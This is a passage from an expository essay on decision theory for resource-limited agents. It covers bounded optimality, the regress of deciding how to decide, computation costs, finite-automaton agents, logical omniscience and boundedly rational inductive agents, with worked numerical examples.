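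Their own standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to programs instead of actions or computations. Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l) be the average utility of running program l on M in the environments the agent might face. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program in L with the highest V(l). Its individual actions may be worse than a perfect reasoner's, as long as no other program for the same machine does better on average.

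The standard excludes tables that M cannot produce in time. A table is *feasible* on M if some program running on M returns every entry on time. Many computable tables are not feasible, because any program for them would still be calculating, and so returning null actions, when an entry was due.

A chess computer with eight megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of program memory can run at most 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian have not yet identified which.

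They do find the best program for a much simpler kind of machine, which runs a list of decision procedures in order until it is interrupted. It then takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first ten seconds, and an agent that has completed nothing scores zero. Some of the possible programs are:

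| Procedures run | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2-second only | 0.16 |
| 5-second only | 0.25 |
| 7-second only | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 |

The 7-second procedure recommends the best actions, but it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time. It would be the best choice if the deadline were known to be eight seconds.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. The machine could use slower neural networks that read more accurately, but the next letter might arrive at any moment. At six letters per minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

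For larger classes of programs, they propose a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst result in sufficiently complex environments is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. The weaker standard makes it easier to combine components that are good enough individually. Both standards rely on a utility function that assigns a number to each history of the environment.

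### Bounded optimality for a partial order

A version of bounded optimality also works with a partial ranking. The derivation below, which is not in Russell and Subramanian's paper, replaces their utility function with a preorder on lotteries, such as stochastic dominance.

1. The machine has finite memory, so the set L of programs it can run is finite. It is also non-empty.
2. Given the probabilities of the environments, each program l leads to a lottery D(l) over outcomes. Any delay caused by the program's calculations affects those outcomes, so the lottery includes the cost of thinking.
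3. Call program l at least as good as program l′ when D(l) ≽ D(l′). This relation is a preorder on programs because ≽ is a preorder on lotteries.
4. Every finite, non-empty set with a preorder has an undominated member. L therefore contains a program that no other program for the machine beats.

As with actions, there may be no best program if the ranking has gaps.

Suppose the delivery robot can recognize a clear corridor immediately but needs d minutes to tell crates from a puddle. It can skip this calculation by treating both obstacles in the same way. Three of its possible programs are:

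| Program | Clear | Crates | Puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | (0, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) |
| Detour around any obstacle | (0, 0) | (15, 0) | (25, 0) |
| Identify the obstacle, then follow SDS | (0, 0) | (15 + d, 0) | (5 + d, 1) |

If d is 2, none of the three dominates another. If d is 10 or more, the second program dominates the third. For example, with d = 11 the third program's outcomes at obstacles are (26, 0) and (16, 1), while the second program's are (25, 0) and (15, 0). SDS was undominated when thinking took no time, but on a slow enough computer it is a bad table to aim for.

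The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find an undominated program. Moving repeatedly from one program to a better one must eventually end, but with 2^67,108,864 programs, it could take longer than the age of the universe. Each step also requires the designer to calculate and compare two lotteries.

Approximation is also harder with a partial order. Russell and Subramanian prove that a system that learns decision procedures from experience can come within a small, known amount of the best program's utility. A partial order doesn't define a distance between programs, so a designer who wants an "almost undominated" program has to add a measure of closeness.

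### Deciding how to decide

An agent may choose an imperfect action because finding the best one takes too much effort. Choosing the best decision procedure may also take too much effort. The agent could use a second procedure to choose the first, but then it has to choose the second procedure, and so on. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) examines whether this regress makes it inconsistent to assume that a limited agent decides in the best way.

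In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a second prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Instead of choosing a prize right away, it could test the number first, or consult a book of algorithms to find a good test.

Lipman builds these options in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, and level 1 adds procedures that compute something before choosing an action. The agent may be uncertain about those procedures, for example about how long they take, so level 2 adds ways to reduce that uncertainty. All the finite levels together may still be incomplete, because a procedure that performs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on doesn't belong to any of them.

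If the construction continues beyond the finite levels, however, it eventually reaches a set of options that needs no more additions because it already includes every way the agent could investigate its options. The proof assumes a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate with one computation. Lipman concludes that it is consistent to assume the agent picks the option it perceives as best, however mistaken that perception is. The modeller carries out this construction, so the agent doesn't have to think through infinitely many levels.

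Lipman replaces the short list of actions in a row of the decision table with a list of everything the agent could do to choose among them. He uses a utility function to describe how the agent perceives these options, but notes that the proof assumes almost nothing about its structure, so the construction works even if the ranking has gaps. The gaps matter in the final step, when the agent picks a best option. The complete set of options can be infinite, and as in the Number Choosing Game, an infinite set may not even have an undominated option. The proof is also non-constructive, so a modeller can't use it to find out what the set contains in a particular case.

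On a finite machine, the regress ends without this construction. L already contains every program for deciding how to decide that fits in memory, including one that spends a second deciding how long to think. The designer compares them all by their results. But the designer has limited time too. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer.

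### Charging for computation

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018), Halpern, Pass and Seeman review two ways of building computational limits into decision theory. In the first, the agent chooses a *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a program, and the machine's complexity counts against choosing it. Complexity could mean the machine's running time, the memory it uses or how hard it is to think of.

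Suppose an agent is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If only average earnings mattered, the agent should answer whenever it was more than 50.05% sure. If the agent is also charged for running time, a quick, unreliable test may be better than a slow, perfect one, and passing may be better than either.

The model assigns value to information that helps only with computation. Suppose a secret is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. The usual theory assigns those digits no value because they reveal nothing about the secret.

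A small penalty for each piece of evidence the agent reads can also explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. After enough evidence, the expected benefit of reading more is less than the penalty, so the agent ignores whatever comes later. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then see the same evidence and stop at opposite conclusions.

In this approach, one chooses a program instead of a table, and the outcome includes the resources used to run it. Halpern and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which requires numerical payoffs. A designer with a partial order could instead list computing time in the outcome, alongside minutes and broken items, but fewer programs would then be comparable.

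The agent also needs beliefs about how its own computations will turn out, and Halpern and colleagues represent these with probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes related work by Halpern and Pass for doing the same. The laws of probability require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. Discovering that two statements are equivalent can take a lot of computation, so an agent that has not finished calculating can't be expected to obey those laws.

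### Agents with a few states

The second approach limits the agent's memory but puts no penalty on using it. The agent is a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed number of internal states. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Andrea Wilson on an automaton that must eventually judge whether the world is in a good or a bad state. When it receives evidence for a long time, the best automaton ignores all but the strongest signal for good and the strongest signal for bad. It also rarely leaves its two most extreme internal states, so the order of the evidence can affect its final judgement.

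Halpern and colleagues study an agent that chooses between a safe action, which always yields 0, and a risky one, which yields 1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad. The world switches between good and bad with a probability of 0.1% per round. The agent receives one of four signals about the world, but only after taking the risky action. Their automaton takes the safe action in its lowest state and the risky one in every other state. The strongest good signal moves it up a state and the strongest bad signal moves it down. From the lowest state, it sometimes moves up at random to test whether the world has improved.

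The automaton averages more than 0.4 per round with five internal states and more than 0.15 with two, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always knew the state of the world. A table for the five-state version needs at most 25 rows, one for each combination of an internal state with one of the four signals or no signal. By contrast, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 signals. This supports the earlier suggestion that a useful table can be highly compressible, at least in a world this simple.

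Like the robot's stored bit, the automaton's state replaces the full history in the table. The automaton can be described without payoffs, but the results need them because they compare averages. With only a partial order, at least one deterministic automaton of a given size is still undominated by the others of that size, because there are finitely many. That guarantee doesn't extend to automata like this one, which move at random with a probability that can take infinitely many values.

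### Agents that miss logical consequences

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. No person comes close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of somebody with 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to check that they are consistent. There are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations of true and false to consider, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

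In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) describes an agent choosing between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. The definition of a square root determines the digit, so in standard theory the box is equivalent to a known sum of money, although a real person would regard it as a gamble.

To represent this, Lipman adds "impossible possible worlds", in which the digit has a value it can't really have. He derives these worlds from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them. The agent has a separate preference relation for each piece of information it might receive. If two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to different preferences, Lipman adds a world in which one is true and the other isn't. Under certain conditions, the agent then behaves as if it maximizes expected utility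 across both the possible and impossible worlds.

A decision table needs no change to describe such an agent. Two differently worded messages are two percepts, and their rows can contain different actions even if the messages are equivalent. The designer, not the agent, needs logical knowledge, because only someone who knows what the box contains can fill in its row correctly. Lipman's model replaces the single ranking of outcomes with a ranking of options for each set of information.

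Each of these rankings must have a utility function, so Lipman's theorem excludes rankings with gaps, though he expects a weaker version to hold for some other kinds of preference. The theorem also excludes many agents with limited time, because it requires the relation "at least as informative as" to be transitive. Suppose an agent has time to deduce B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. For that agent, A is at least as informative as B, and B is at least as informative as C, but A is not at least as informative as C.

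### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for an agent that faces a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for its choice and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The set could be all the hypotheses a computer can evaluate within a certain time.

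A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent has to keep testing its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards from the promises must grow without limit.

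For instance, suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a sure payment and the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A logically omniscient agent would know each digit, but an agent that can't predict the digits better than chance will learn to choose the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

The standard also works when an option's payoff depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options in advance would know its own choice, and would then want to choose differently. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

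Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it predicts, up to that budget. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money, and small regular allowances let the agent test them again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

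This approach replaces a completed table with a procedure for learning what to do. It relies heavily on numerical payoffs, because the auction and the tests add up differences between rewards and promises, which a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't define.

Its guarantees also apply only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not bet sensibly on digits of π at the start, and they argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. This is a serious restriction for an agent with a limited lifetime. However badly it behaves in its first million rounds, it could still meet both conditions if it continued forever, so the standard doesn't rule out any finite table.
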